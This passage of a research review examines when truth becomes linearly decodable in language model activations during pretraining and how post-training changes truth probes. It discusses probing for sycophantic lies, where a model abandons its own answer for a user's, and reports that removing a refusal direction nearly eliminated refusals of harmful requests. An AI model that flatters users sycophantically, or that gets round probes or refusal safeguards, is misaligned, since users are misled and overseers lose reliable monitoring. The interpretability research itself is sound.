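The researchers next trained all the parameters of a one-layer model, using 512 subjects, 512 attributes, 256-dimensional activations and $\rho = 0.99$. Throughout training, they fitted logistic-regression probes to tell true sequences from false ones and tested the probes on equal numbers of each.

Within 1,000 batches of 128 sequences, the model had memorized the facts and completed over 99% of true sequences correctly. On false sequences, it gave the memorized answer almost as much probability, though that answer is nearly always wrong there. The probe at the second subject abruptly started to succeed only after about 7,500 batches. By then the model had trained on about a million sequences, of which only about 10,000 were false. At roughly the same time, the model began to lower the probability of the memorized answer on false sequences.

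The delay may occur because memorizing a fact reduces the loss by about nine bits each time its attribute comes up in a true sequence, while inferring $T$ reduces it by 0.08 bits per sequence. Raising $\rho$, which makes the reduction from inferring $T$ smaller, delayed the linear encoding further, but the encoding still appeared at $\rho = 0.999$.

The trained model also relied on cancellation, though partly through a different mechanism. Along the main direction of variation, the vector for each subject was roughly the negative of the vector for its attribute, so the two averaged to nearly zero. Probes did no better than chance before the normalization step and succeeded after it, as the theory predicts.

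In the simplified model with fixed attention, truth can become decodable without clustered falsehoods in the training data. The cancelling structure emerged even at $\rho = 1$, when the training data contained no false sequences, and the model could separate false pairs from true ones without ever having seen a false pair. The way normalization shapes the training updates was enough to produce this structure. When attention could also change during training, the structure did not emerge at $\rho = 1$. The analysis suggests that this happens because training on true sequences pushes the model to attend only to the current subject, so information about the first pair never reaches the prediction.

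### From artificial sequences to sentences

Ravfogel and colleagues moved closer to real text by using CounterFact, a collection of simple factual sentences about, for example, which language a person speaks. They made false versions by swapping in an attribute from another sentence of the same kind, and paired sentences so that both were true or both were false. Small transformers with two, five or nine layers, now including feed-forward networks, again memorized the facts first and developed a linear encoding of truth later. By the end of training, a probe on the final layer separated true from false almost perfectly.

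Each of these models learned only one relation, such as where people work, so the experiment shows that the same order of events occurs with real sentences, but not that the models formed a single truth direction for several relations. The researchers leave that question to future work.

They also looked for signs of the hypothesis in Llama-3-8B, a finished model that had not been trained on paired sentences. They had the model complete statements about the languages people speak, after either true or false statements of the same kind. The correct answer was 4.55 times less probable after two false statements than after two true ones. Adding a difference-in-means direction from false to true at layer 11 tended to raise this probability again.

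The drop is consistent with models treating falsehood as a property of the whole passage. The edit is harder to interpret because it changed the activations of every token at that layer. It may have changed how the model processed the earlier statements, or directly affected the sentence the model was completing.

### Pythia-6.9B

The two-phase account predicts that in real training runs, models will recall facts well before a probe can decode truth. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on 15 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. Each prompt contained four CounterFact statements, and the first three were either all true or all false.

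The table gives three measurements taken at the last statement. Memorization is the share of cases in which the model's most probable next token was the correct one. The entropy gap is how much more uncertain the model was about that token after false statements than after true ones. The last column gives the AUROC of a linear probe that predicts whether the surrounding statements are true, so the probe tests for something like the hidden bit $T$ rather than the truth of a single sentence.

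| Training step | Memorization | Entropy gap | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.383 |
| 512 | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.435 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 0.242 | 0.219 | 0.587 |
| 5,000 | 0.435 | 0.217 | 0.648 |
| 10,000 | 0.547 | 0.286 | 0.667 |
| 20,000 | 0.655 | 0.355 | 0.754 |
| 40,000 | 0.727 | 0.329 | 0.759 |
| 60,000 | 0.772 | 0.421 | 0.802 |
| 80,000 | 0.822 | 0.419 | 0.799 |
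| 100,000 | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.818 |
| 110,000 | 0.849 | 0.485 | 0.835 |
| 120,000 | 0.842 | 0.536 | 0.835 |
| 130,000 | 0.858 | 0.565 | 0.783 |
| 143,000 | 0.875 | 0.518 | 0.831 |

The entropy gap kept widening late in training while memorization levelled off, which the researchers interpret as a trace of the two phases. The separation is much less clear than in the artificial setting. All three measures started to rise together between steps 1,000 and 3,000, and there was no period when the model had memorized most of the facts but the probe still failed. By step 20,000, memorization had reached 75% of its final value, and the probe's AUROC had risen 77% of the way from chance to its final value.

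Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this is because Pythia's training data keeps introducing new facts, while the small models' data included all their facts from the start. Each fact might go through both phases at its own time, and averaging over many facts would blur the phases into one gradual rise. Tracking individual facts across checkpoints would test this explanation.

Small changes in the table mean little. The AUROC at step 0 is 0.383, which is 0.117 below chance level. The untrained model has learned nothing about the statements, so this gap probably reflects random variation or a quirk of how the prompts are split. The dip to 0.783 at step 130,000 is less than half as large relative to the neighbouring checkpoints, so it may not reflect a real change in the model either.

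The entropy gap may also arise because statements with randomly swapped attributes are odd as well as false, and a model may become less certain after any odd text. Comparing these false statements with equally improbable true ones would separate the two effects.

Normalization did not appear to create the linear separation in Pythia, where the decodable signal built up gradually over many layers. This isn't surprising, because Pythia's feed-forward networks can respond to combinations of features and so could detect a matching pair without normalization. The paper presents normalization as one plausible route to a truth direction, not the only one. Pythia mainly reproduces the behaviour, a growing loss of confidence after false statements.

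### Amber and the early plateau

An older and denser series of checkpoints had suggested that most of the rise comes early. In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) probed 360 checkpoints of Amber, a seven-billion-parameter model from the open-model project LLM360. They tested five properties, including whether an answer from TruthfulQA is true. For each property, they fitted 11,520 probes, one for each of the 32 layers at each checkpoint.

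Probe accuracy rose during the first part of pretraining and then fluctuated. It was highest in the middle layers. Qian and colleagues conclude that models already encode these concepts linearly early in pretraining.

The TruthfulQA results may overstate how well early checkpoints represent truth. The researchers split the statements into training and test data at random, so a TruthfulQA probe can do well by recognising how true and false answers in that dataset are worded. Liu and colleagues' TruthfulQA probe, for instance, was barely better than chance on other datasets. A model could plausibly encode these differences in wording long before it has learned many facts.

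For "robustness", another of the five properties, the probe had to distinguish ordinary film-review sentences from copies in which 5% of the letters had changed case. This task requires no knowledge of the world, but its curve also rose and then levelled off, so the shape of a curve isn't enough to identify what a model has learned.

Qian and colleagues report two phases, fitting and compression, based on estimates of mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The names come from earlier work on smaller networks, in which activations first gain information about the labels and then lose information about the input. These phases have no direct connection to memorization followed by truth encoding.

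### OLMo-3

On a harder test, probe error does not plateau early. Wu and Wei used their minimal pairs from Wikidata to probe 12 checkpoints of OLMo-3, fitting a new last-token probe at each one. The table gives the error (1 − AUROC) with a million labels.

| Point in training | OLMo-3 7B | OLMo-3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint tested (step 10,000 for 7B, 15,000 for 32B) | 0.286 | 0.177 |
| End of stage 1 (step 1,413,814 for 7B, 656,000 for 32B) | 0.151 | 0.103 |
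| End of stage 2 | 0.105 | not tested |
| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |

Much of the fall in error came before the first checkpoint in the table. At step 10,000, the 7B model had completed less than 1% of stage 1, but its error had fallen from 0.5 to 0.286, 55% of the way to the released model's error. For the 32B model, the figure is 75%. The checkpoints therefore start too late to show when truth first became decodable, or whether the change was sudden.

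The error continued to fall during the rest of stage 1. If it fell by the same proportion with each doubling of training steps, that proportion was about 9% in both models. Doubling model size reduced the error more, by 18% in this family. Wu and Wei suggest that a single law might cover both model size and training length, but they don't fit one.

In the 7B model, stage 2 reduced the error from 0.151 to 0.105 in 47,684 steps, about 3% as many as stage 1. At the stage 1 rate, reaching 0.105 would have taken a run about 17 times as long, so the amount of training is unlikely to be the main reason for the fall. Two other factors could explain it, but the checkpoints don't separate their effects. Stage 2 uses a smaller, more carefully chosen mix of text, with more questions, answers and instructions. Developers also usually lower the learning rate, the size of each update to the weights, towards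 the end of training, and this alone can improve a model quickly.

The released 7B model did slightly worse (0.111) than the stage 2 checkpoint (0.105). With only one training run, a difference this small may be due to chance.

The difference between OLMo-3 and Amber probably comes more from the difficulty of their tests than from how the models learn. Wu and Wei's minimal pairs include many obscure facts, so a model still has some to learn late in training, and the pairs contain few wording differences that a model could use early in training.

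### Why a curve rises

A falling error looks like a model gradually developing a representation of truth, but three different changes could produce it.

The simplest explanation is that the model learns more facts as it trains. In the previous section, the error of a perfect probe on a model that has learned a share $k$ of the facts was $E = (1-k)^2/2$. By that formula, OLMo-3 7B would need to have learned 24% of the facts by step 10,000, 45% by the end of stage 1 and 54% by the end of stage 2. These shares are plausible for a dataset full of obscure names, so learning more facts could explain the whole curve by itself, as it could explain why error falls with model size.

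Pythia is different because the researchers also measured its recall. At the last checkpoint, the model completed 87.5% of the statements correctly. If it could judge the same share of the earlier statements in the prompt, the formula would give a perfect probe an AUROC of 0.99, even with only one earlier statement. The actual probe reached 0.83. At step 3,000, with 24% recall, the formula gives 0.71 and the probe reached 0.59. So something besides missing knowledge limited the probe throughout training. The comparison is rough, because a model can complete a sentence correctly by guessing a common answer, and the probe depends on the model carrying its judgement forward to the last statement.

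A second possible explanation is that the model learns the chat format. Wu and Wei's last-token probe reads the end of a chat template, which comes after the statement. An early checkpoint might represent the statement's truth at its full stop but not carry that information forward, because it has been trained on little text in which a reply follows. Training on questions and instructions in stage 2 could teach it to do so, which would lower the probe's error without changing how the model represents truth at the full stop.

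The third possibility is an easier readout, in which information already in the activations changes into a form that a weighted sum can extract. After 1,000 batches in the artificial setting, the model had learned which attribute belonged to which subject, but no linear probe could tell true pairs from false ones. By batch 7,500, the same knowledge was arranged differently in the activations.

Training a more flexible probe at every checkpoint would help detect such a change, because its error should fall earlier than the linear probe's. In finished models, including OLMo-3, small neural networks did no better than linear probes on these statements, but this is weak evidence about early checkpoints, where the information may be harder to decode linearly. Probe error also depends on the number of labels. On the released 7B model, it was 0.21 with 1,000 labels and 0.111 with a million. When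 labels are scarce, a checkpoint can therefore have lower error just because the probe needs fewer labels to learn from its activations.

Other tests could separate the three explanations. To test for new knowledge, researchers could track the probe on a fixed set of facts that the model already completes correctly at an early checkpoint. Suppose the probe's AUROC on all facts rises from 0.75 to 0.90. If its AUROC on the fixed set stays at 0.98, new knowledge explains the rise. If it climbs from 0.80 to 0.98, the format or the readout has changed. Researchers could then probe both the bare statement, at its full stop, and the chat template to see whether the format is responsible.

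### What one training run can't show

This evidence comes from one training run each of Pythia-6.9B, Amber and the two OLMo-3 models. If a run were repeated with different random starting weights, or with the same text in a different order, truth might become decodable earlier or later in training.

Results from small models suggest that timing and mechanism vary between training runs. Ravfogel and colleagues trained three-layer models from five random starting points. In four of the five runs, the model computed truth at the first attribute and then copied it to the next token. In the models trained on CounterFact, memorization took about the same time in every run, but the runs differed in how early in training the model began to lose confidence after a false statement. If models this small differ between runs, the training step at which a probe succeeds in one large model doesn't reliably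 predict when a probe will succeed in another.

A single run also can't establish what caused the change. Knowledge, the learning rate and the mix of text all change as training proceeds, so a measure can rise together with memorization without depending on it. The two OLMo-3 models agree, which is mildly reassuring. In both, error fell by about 9% per doubling in stage 1 and by roughly another 30% over the later stages. But the two models share much of their training recipe, so any effect of that recipe would appear in both.

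Testing whether clustered falsehoods lead a model to encode truth would require training two models on the same statements, arranged differently. One model's training text would group the false statements together, and the other's would scatter them at random among true ones. If the hypothesis is right, truth should become linearly decodable sooner, or more completely, in the first model. Ravfogel and colleagues come closest to this test with their artificial language. They vary how often sequences are true, but the truth of the first statement always determines whether the second is reliable, so the strength of that link stays fixed.

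## Probes before and after post-training

Post-training starts from the pretrained weights, so a base model and its post-trained version have the same number of layers and the same activation width. A probe fitted on the base model can score the post-trained model's activations directly, whereas separately trained models would first need a mapping between their activations.

Let $h$ be the base model's activation for a statement and $h'$ the post-trained model's activation at the same token and layer. The old probe's score becomes

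$$w \cdot h' = w \cdot h + w \cdot (h' - h)$$

If post-training shifts every activation by the same vector, all the scores change by the same amount. The AUROC stays the same, but a fixed cut-off may stop working. If true and false statements shift by different amounts along $w$, the AUROC can change. Refitting the probe on the post-trained model tests only whether truth is still decodable. The refitted probe can succeed where the old one fails, because truth may now lie along a different direction.

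### The base model's probe on its descendants

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested the probe from the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on two post-trained versions of it. One is Meta's Instruct version. The other, from the Allen Institute for AI, has had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example replies. They computed difference-in-means directions at layer 12 of all three models, and the directions had high cosine similarity.

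They then trained probes on five datasets of true and false statements and tested them on a sixth. The table gives the percent accuracy on each test dataset.

| Test dataset | Base probe on base | SFT probe on SFT | Base probe on SFT | Instruct probe on Instruct | Base probe on Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.06 | 84.50 | 85.32 | 94.65 | 95.91 |
| Spanish words | 97.16 | 98.45 | 98.88 | 95.18 | 98.94 |
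| Inventors | 92.72 | 91.96 | 93.12 | 88.73 | 92.18 |
| Animal classes | 97.20 | 96.01 | 95.64 | 98.75 | 96.46 |
| Element symbols | 92.02 | 94.87 | 97.02 | 96.18 | 95.13 |
| Scientific facts | 77.05 | 77.58 | 77.72 | 82.47 | 80.86 |

On the Instruct model, the base probe averages 93.2% and the model's own probe 92.7%. The base probe's largest lead, 3.76 points on Spanish words, is about 13 of 354 statements, so it is weak evidence that the base probe is better. But reusing the base probe clearly loses little accuracy. On Mistral-7B and its Instruct version, the base probe was at most 0.16 points worse than the Instruct probe on any dataset, and up to 4.72 points better.

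The change in the first row is larger. The base probe correctly classifies 81% of city statements in the base model and 96% of the same statements in the Instruct model. The probe is the same in both cases, so the improvement must come from the activations. Either true and false statements lie further apart along the probe's direction, or they are better placed around its cut-off, and AUROCs would show which.

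These results are limited because none of the six datasets consists of negated statements, so the direction that survives could track association instead of truth. This is a real possibility at layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found that the general and the polarity-sensitive directions were about equally strong in this Instruct model.

The paper also gives two accounts of how the directions were fitted. The main text describes prompts with four labelled examples, after which the model answers "TRUE" or "FALSE", while the appendix describes bare statements. If the probe read the end of the four-example prompts, it may have detected the answer the model was about to give, and both models answer with the same two words.

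Du and colleagues dropped an SFT version of Mistral from the probe tests because it performed at chance on these datasets. In a separate experiment, this model gave "TRUE" an average probability of 78% on false negated statements about Spanish words. Excluding it is reasonable when the aim is to compare working models, but it means the evidence for stability comes only from models that could do the task after post-training.

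### Copying activations and steering

Du and colleagues also repeated Marks and Tegmark's swapping experiment between base and post-trained models. They replaced an activation in one model's run on a false statement with the matching activation from the other model's run on a true statement. At the positions that affect the answer, base activations almost always shifted the post-trained model's answer towards "TRUE", but post-trained activations often failed to do the same in the base model.

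They conclude that post-training keeps the base model's representations of facts and adds new ones. They also suggest that truth probes transfer in either direction between base and post-trained models, but they only tested transfer from base to post-trained. The failed copies are a reason to test transfer from post-trained to base before relying on it.

To test whether the old direction still affects answers, they added it to the activations at layers 8 to 12 for false statements and subtracted it for true ones. For false statements, they measured

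$$\text{IE} = \frac{\tilde{P}^- - P^-}{1 - P^-}$$

Here $P^-$ is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" before the edit, and $\tilde{P}^-$ is the same average afterwards. An effect of 1 would mean that the edited model gave "TRUE" a probability of 1 for every false statement. If $P^-$ is −0.6, for example, an effect of 0.9 raises it to 0.84. Marks and Tegmark divided the change by the gap between true and false statements instead, so their effects aren't directly comparable.

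In the Instruct model, the base direction had effects between 0.66 and 0.90 across the six datasets, and the model's own direction had effects between 0.62 and 0.88. The two differed by no more than 0.04 on any dataset. The SFT model and the Instruct version of Mistral gave similar results.

Du and colleagues' results on refusal suggest that not every direction transfers between models with such similar weights. They computed a refusal direction in each model from the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Adding its own direction made the Instruct model refuse all of 100 harmless requests, but adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8. Removing its own direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction left them at 95%.

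The comparison is imperfect because the base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so its "refusal direction" may mostly represent harmfulness. The base direction also worked fairly well in the SFT model, where adding it made the model refuse 85% of harmless requests. Still, the results show that directions don't always transfer between models with shared starting weights, which makes the stability of the truth direction more informative.

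### Sycophantic lies move further away

Ying and colleagues found that post-training changes how different kinds of truth relate to one another. They trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional claims, then tested whether these probes could detect sycophantic lies, meaning replies in which the model abandons its own answer for one that an expert user favours.

The AUROC was 0.74 in base Llama models with 70 and 8 billion parameters, but 0.62 in the 70B chat version and 0.59 in the 8B chat version. Transfer from sycophancy to the ordinary truth types also got worse, and the probe directions became less similar. A third Llama model and several Qwen models showed the same pattern.

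The size of the drop is easier to judge as a distance. If the scores of lies and honest replies follow normal distributions with equal spread, the distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is

$$d = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. An AUROC of 0.74 corresponds to a distance of 0.91, while 0.62 corresponds to 0.43 and 0.59 to 0.32. Post-training therefore removed about half of the separation in the larger model and about two thirds in the smaller one.

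Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The comparison can't establish that, because training a model to please users could change both its behaviour and its activations without one causing the other. The test data are also a problem. If each model wrote its own replies, the base and chat versions were tested on different examples. If both were given the chat model's replies, the base model was tested on lies it hadn't written. An AUROC of 0.74 is also too low for a reliable detector, so the link was not strong even before post-training weakened it.

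### Why the two findings are compatible

Du and colleagues compare one kind of truth across two models, while Ying and colleagues train new probes for each model and compare two kinds of truth within it. The direction for ordinary facts can stay the same while the direction for sycophancy changes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that post-training leaves the factual direction unchanged but moves the sycophancy direction from 45 to 75 degrees away from it. The factual directions before and after have a cosine of 1, as expected from Du and colleagues' account. The cosine between factual truth and sycophancy falls from 0.71 to 0.26, in line with Ying and colleagues' result. The sycophancy direction must have turned by at least 30 degrees, so a sycophancy probe trained on the base model should lose accuracy on the chat model.

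That prediction can be tested by applying probes trained on the base model to the chat model. If the probes for both factual truth and sycophancy still worked perfectly, it would be hard to explain why the two kinds of truth had moved apart, except by a change in how activations vary for other reasons, which also affects how well a probe transfers.

The findings would conflict more directly if the base model's factual probe failed on Ying and colleagues' own factual claims in the chat model. A second test would apply the same probe to the chat model's sycophantic replies. If it still scored 0.74, the sycophancy data would not have moved relative to the base probe's direction, and the drop to 0.59 would come from the newly fitted factual probe. That would be hard to reconcile with the stable direction that Du and colleagues report. Both groups studied Llama-3.1-8B and its Instruct version,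 so both tests could be run on that pair of models.

For now, a factual probe that still works on facts after post-training can't be assumed to detect sycophancy as well as it did before.

### A more readable model

Wu and Wei fitted new probes after each stage of OLMo-3's post-training, so their results measure how well a new probe can read truth at each stage, not whether an earlier probe still works. They tested the model after SFT, after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two replies, and in its final version, called Instruct at 7 billion parameters and Think at 32 billion. They used the same minimal pairs and chat template as for the pretraining checkpoints. The table gives the error of the last-token probe.

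| Model | Labels | Base model | Post-trained versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.16 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 1,000,000 | 0.111 | about 0.096 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.11 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 1,000,000 | 0.072 | about 0.062 |

With a million labels, the error fell by about 14% in both models. That is the improvement expected from a base model about 1.7 times as large, given how error falls with size in this family. The three post-trained versions were within 0.002 of one another, so almost all of the gain was present after SFT. With 1,000 labels, the error fell by roughly a quarter to a third. DPO lowered it further only in the smaller model, from 0.16 to 0.14.

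These gains are largest when labels are scarce, which suggests that post-training makes the relevant information easier to find. Most of the gains probably don't come from new knowledge. The chat template is a likely reason for them, because SFT trains the model on text in that format. The template may also explain the improvement late in OLMo-3's pretraining.

Qwen2.5 shows a similar improvement at all seven sizes. With 100,000 labels, the error in the Instruct versions was 0.60 to 0.87 times that of the base models. Formulas fitted to the base models overestimated the error for every combination of Instruct model and label count, by 0.084 on average, so a developer who used base-model results to plan a monitor would have expected too much error, at least on this task. The post-trained Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B did not show this improvement. Their errors were 0.036 and 0.037, slightly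 above the 0.032 that the trend for base Qwen3.5 models predicts at that size.

These curves don't show whether a probe trained on the base model would still work after post-training. Suppose a statement's truth affects only the first entry of the activations in the base model, and only the second entry, but more strongly, in the post-trained model. A probe refitted to the post-trained model would improve, as in the table, while the base model's probe would fall to chance. Du and colleagues' results make a change this complete unlikely for Llama, but nobody has reported the equivalent test for OLMo-3's post-training stages.

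### Reusing probes across OLMo-3 checkpoints

*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (Liu, Lun and colleagues, 2026) did reuse probes on OLMo-3, but between pretraining checkpoints and for a different property. Given a question, its probes predict whether the model will answer correctly. This is meant to save developers from generating thousands of answers at every checkpoint.

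For each question, they sampled eight answers from the model and used the share that were correct as the training target. To compute an AUROC, they counted a question as a success if at least half the answers were correct. The questions came from six benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

The probe that worked is a small transformer rather than a linear probe. It takes in the activations from all 32 layers of OLMo-3 7B. At step 800,000, its AUROC averaged 0.79 over the six benchmarks. Linear probes averaged 0.58, no better than a prediction based on the probability the model assigned to the text.

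A transformer probe trained at step 200,000 had an AUROC of 0.764 on that checkpoint and 0.751 on the last one. A probe trained at step 1,400,000 had an AUROC of 0.778 on the last checkpoint. On the last checkpoint of Apertus-8B, another open model, a probe trained at step 400,000 had an AUROC of 0.743, compared with 0.786 for a probe trained on that checkpoint.

Liu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the link between activations and correctness is a fixed property of the architecture. That claim is too strong, because every transfer was between checkpoints of the same training run. The relevant test would be to transfer a probe to a separately trained model with the same architecture.

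The probe may also rely on question difficulty. Hard questions tend to remain hard throughout training, so a probe that detected difficulty would transfer well even if it picked up little about the state of the model. One of the paper's own experiments, which added random noise to the weights of the step-800,000 checkpoint, supports this explanation. The share of correct answers fell from 0.50 to 0.29, but the probe's average prediction fell only from 0.52 to 0.46. Its AUROC hardly changed, so it still ranked the questions about as well, but its predictions missed most of the loss in ability. A classifier given only the questions would show how much of the ranking depends on difficulty.

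The study therefore offers little evidence about whether linear truth directions are stable. Its linear probes were too weak for a transfer test to show much, and a model can correctly classify a statement as true or false without being able to solve a mathematics problem.

### Heads that keep their role

Some of the structure that descendants inherit is in the attention heads, the units that work in parallel within each attention layer. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines these heads in language models and in vision-language models built from them. Here "truthful" means faithful to a supplied text or image, whether or not that source is accurate.

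Researchers gave each model a context, a question and an answer that was either faithful to the context or made up. They trained a linear probe on each attention head's output at the answer's last token. The probe's accuracy on held-out examples became the head's Truth Score. They then compared models by correlating the scores of heads in the same positions.

Within a family, the correlations were between 0.77 and 0.98 when the models were probed on comparable data. One family was Vicuna-7B, a chat model derived from Llama, and its vision-language descendants LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT. Another was Qwen2.5-7B and two of its descendants. When the language and vision-language models were probed on different datasets, the correlations in the Vicuna family fell to between 0.51 and 0.64. Correlations between Vicuna and the unrelated Mistral-7B were 0.04 to 0.08.

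The contrast with Mistral is less informative than it looks, because heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer. Head 5 in Vicuna has no particular relation to head 5 in Mistral. Two separately trained models could have equally useful heads in different positions and still show a correlation near zero. Matching heads by what they do would be a fairer test of whether unrelated models have similar ones.

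Choi and colleagues plausibly attribute the inheritance to small changes in the weights. By their measure of average difference, the attention weights of Vicuna and its LLaVA descendants differed by about 0.03, while those of Vicuna and Mistral differed by about 1.01. They add that the best heads lie mostly in later layers, which change least, and report that 16 of LLaVA-1.5's top 20 heads are in layers 10 to 31. But those layers make up 69% of the model, so about 14 of the 20 would be there by chance.

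The scores also have a practical use. Choi and colleagues multiply each head's output by

$$g = 1 + \lambda \cdot \text{norm}(S)$$

where $S$ is the head's Truth Score, "norm" rescales the scores and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Heads with high scores then contribute more to the residual stream. Scores from the base model reduced errors in its vision-language descendants about as much as scores measured on the descendants themselves.

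This doesn't show that the base model's probes would work in the descendants, because Choi and colleagues trained new probes for each model. A head could keep the same Truth Score even if the direction that separates faithful from made-up answers changed completely. Applying the weight vector of each base-model probe to the corresponding head in the descendant would test this, and is easy because the models share an architecture.
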